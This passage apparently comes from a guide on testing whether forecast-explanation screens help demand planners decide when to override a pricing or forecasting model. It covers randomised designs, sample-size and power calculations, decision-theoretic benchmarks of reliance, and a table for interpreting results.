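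In Zalando's first experiment, Huelden and colleagues ranked groups of similar products by recent revenue, divided the ranking into sets of 32 and blocked overrides for 16 groups in each set. This gave the blocked and unblocked halves a similar mix of high- and low-revenue products.

In the second experiment, managers' discounts reached only about 7% of the product-country combinations. Blocking the discounts cut revenue sharply for those products but had no significant effect on revenue across the whole range. A company comparing screens could miss an effect in the same way if it averages over all products. Looking only at overridden products doesn't solve this, because the screen may change which products planners override. The company can instead choose the products in advance, such as those that planners changed most often last year.

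The company should keep the model fixed during the trial. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) points out that managers' overrides change the demand signals that a pricing algorithm later learns from. If the model retrains partway through, overrides made on one screen can alter the forecasts on another.

Keeping the trial secret, as Zalando did at first, is hard to justify when the company holds planners responsible for empty shelves. It seems fairer to tell them that the software will ignore, say, one override in ten at random. The company should exempt overrides for product recalls and confirmed customer orders, along with any that could lose more than a set amount if ignored, and stop the trial if total losses pass a limit. The exempted overrides are probably among the best, so the trial will understate what overrides are worth.

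### How many forecasts and planners

A panel's effect is likely to be small compared with the ordinary scatter in sales. Suppose the company wants to detect a change of 0.1 standard deviations, which is €40 per item-week if weekly costs have a standard deviation of €400. It wants an 80% chance of finding an effect of that size (the *power*) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of independent item-weeks per screen is

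n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.842 from the 80%.

That sounds manageable, but item-weeks handled by the same planner aren't independent, because a cautious planner is cautious every week. If each planner contributes 200 item-weeks and the correlation between them is 0.05, the company has to multiply the sample by

1 + (200 − 1) × 0.05 = 10.95.

It now needs about 17,200 item-weeks per screen, or 86 planners, and 344 planners for all four screens. Few companies have that many.

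Randomising within planners helps a lot because each planner's general caution affects both screens and cancels out. If each planner uses each screen for 100 item-weeks, the variance left in her own comparison is 2 × 0.95 / 100 = 0.019, in squared standard deviations. The average across planners needs a variance of (0.1 / 2.802)² ≈ 0.00127, so about 15 planners are enough.

*Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes a pricing experiment that randomised cases in a similar way. A company that sells to other businesses randomly assigned each incoming price request and collected more than 2,000 in eight working days.

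This design is weakened by planners remembering what they have seen. A planner who reads "promotion +275" on Monday knows on Tuesday that the model uses promotions, even if Tuesday's screen shows only the forecast. This carry-over makes the screens' effects look more alike than they are. Changing the order of the screens doesn't remove it, because planners who see the drivers first still remember them when they see the forecast alone.

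A third design avoids most of the problem. All planners start with the forecast alone for 200 item-weeks. The company then randomly assigns each planner to one screen for another 200 and compares how much each group changed.

| Design | Planners for two screens | Planners for four screens |
|---|---|---|
| One screen per planner | 172 | 344 |
| Every planner uses every screen | 15 | 30 |
| One screen per planner, compared with her own earlier results | 30 | 60 |

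The third design is probably best for a driver panel, although planners who share an office may still talk about what they see. A company with only 30 planners should test two screens, because it has too few planners to test four well.

The smaller figures apply only if planners' habits are stable and a screen helps everyone equally. If the benefit varies between planners with a standard deviation of 0.1, the figure of 15 planners rises to 23. A company that makes several comparisons between screens also needs more planners, or it will mistake chance differences for real ones.

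The choice of outcome can further reduce the number of item-weeks needed. Much of the variation in final error comes from unpredictable demand, which also affects the baseline forecast's error, so much of it cancels out in forecast value added. Suppose the standard deviation is 150 cases for final error but 75 for forecast value added. A gain of 15 cases is then 0.1 standard deviations of final error but 0.2 of forecast value added, so the company needs only a quarter as many item-weeks if it measures forecast value added.

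The company needs a separate sample size calculation for how often planners accept bad forecasts. To detect a fall in that rate from 50% to 40%, it needs about 390 bad forecasts per screen, before allowing for differences between planners. If one forecast in five is bad, that requires about 1,950 item-weeks per screen.

### The best score a screen allows

If planners do no better with a driver panel, the panel may contain nothing useful, or the planners may not be using what it contains. Retraining the planners helps only in the second case. Guo, Hullman and their co-authors distinguish these cases by calculating how well a perfect decision-maker could do with the same information.

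Suppose 100 forecasts include a promotion, and the retailer has cancelled 20 of the promotions without anyone updating the calendar. The planner has heard nothing and must decide whether to keep each promotion or switch it off. Each mistake costs €300. These figures are invented:

| Screen | Fewest mistakes possible | Planners' mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 20 | 24 |
| Drivers | 20 | 24 |
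| Drivers, with old calendar entries flagged | 10 | 17 |

The line "promotion +275" looks the same in all 100 cases, so even trained planners can do no better with it than keep every promotion and be wrong 20 times. The flag appears on 22 forecasts, and 16 of those promotions have been cancelled. Removing the promotion from all 22 forecasts leaves ten mistakes, the six promotions that were still on and the four cancellations without a flag. The flag could therefore save €3,000 compared with the best use of the drivers alone, but the planners still make seven more mistakes than they would by following the flag every time.

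Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show how to divide such a shortfall further. Suppose the planners switched off 11 promotions, seven of them correctly. Switching off 11 of the flagged promotions instead would get eight right on average, leaving 15 mistakes in total. So five of the planners' seven extra mistakes come from overriding too rarely (*reliance loss*), and two from overriding the wrong forecasts (*discrimination loss*). The planners mainly need encouragement to act on the flag.

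Guo and colleagues applied the method to the law-school test questions in Bansal's experiment and found the reverse. People relied on the AI too much, but this hurt their performance only a little; most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In the hotel-review experiment, even perfect use of people's own answers would have improved only slightly on the AI alone, so no explanation could have produced much complementary performance. A company can make this check before it pays for a trial.

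A company can run a pilot without drivers to find out what planners miss, as *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends. Drivers are calculated from the inputs and the forecast, so they add no information for someone who already uses the inputs perfectly. They help only if they point out something planners would otherwise overlook. The paper also disputes Fok and Weld's view that an explanation must let people check the answer. For example, telling planners that the model is often wrong about new products may lead them to use what they know, even though it doesn't verify any forecast.

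The calculation can be misleading because, with hundreds of products, almost every week is unique, and software can find a rule that would have been perfect in hindsight. The company should work out the best rule on some weeks and score it on others.

### Reading the results

| Result | Likely meaning | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Planners accept fewer bad forecasts and as many good ones, and costs fall | The panel helps them find errors | Adopt it, and keep a small group on the old screen to check that the benefit lasts |
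| Planners accept more good and more bad forecasts | The panel persuades them | Remove persuasive text, or send the safest forecasts straight to ordering |
| Planners accept fewer good and fewer bad forecasts | The panel gives them more numbers to dispute | Ask for a source and an amount with each override |
| Planners find the bad forecasts, but costs don't fall | They change them by the wrong amount | Let them correct inputs and rerun the model |
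| The list of inputs does as well as the drivers | Planners mainly need to know what the model includes | Use the list |
| Planners catch wrong inputs but leave out their own news | The panel crowds out private information | Ask for news before showing the drivers |
| Shuffled drivers do as well as real ones | Planners aren't using the amounts | Drop the amounts, or show past results next to them |
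| Adding confidence changes nothing | Planners can't act on the interval | Use it to calculate stock or to choose which forecasts they review |
| Planners beat their own forecasts but not the untouched model | There is no complementary performance | Let the model decide by default, and have planners report news |
| The best possible score is hardly better than with the forecast alone | The screen contains too little useful information | Show different information, such as the age of each input |
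| The best possible score is much better, but planners don't get near it | They aren't using the information well | Change the layout or train them |
| The panel works in the sandbox but not in live use | Real errors are rarer, or planners have no time to look | Shorten the review list |
| Trust rises, but costs and acceptance stay the same | Planners like the panel | Don't count this as a benefit to forecasting |
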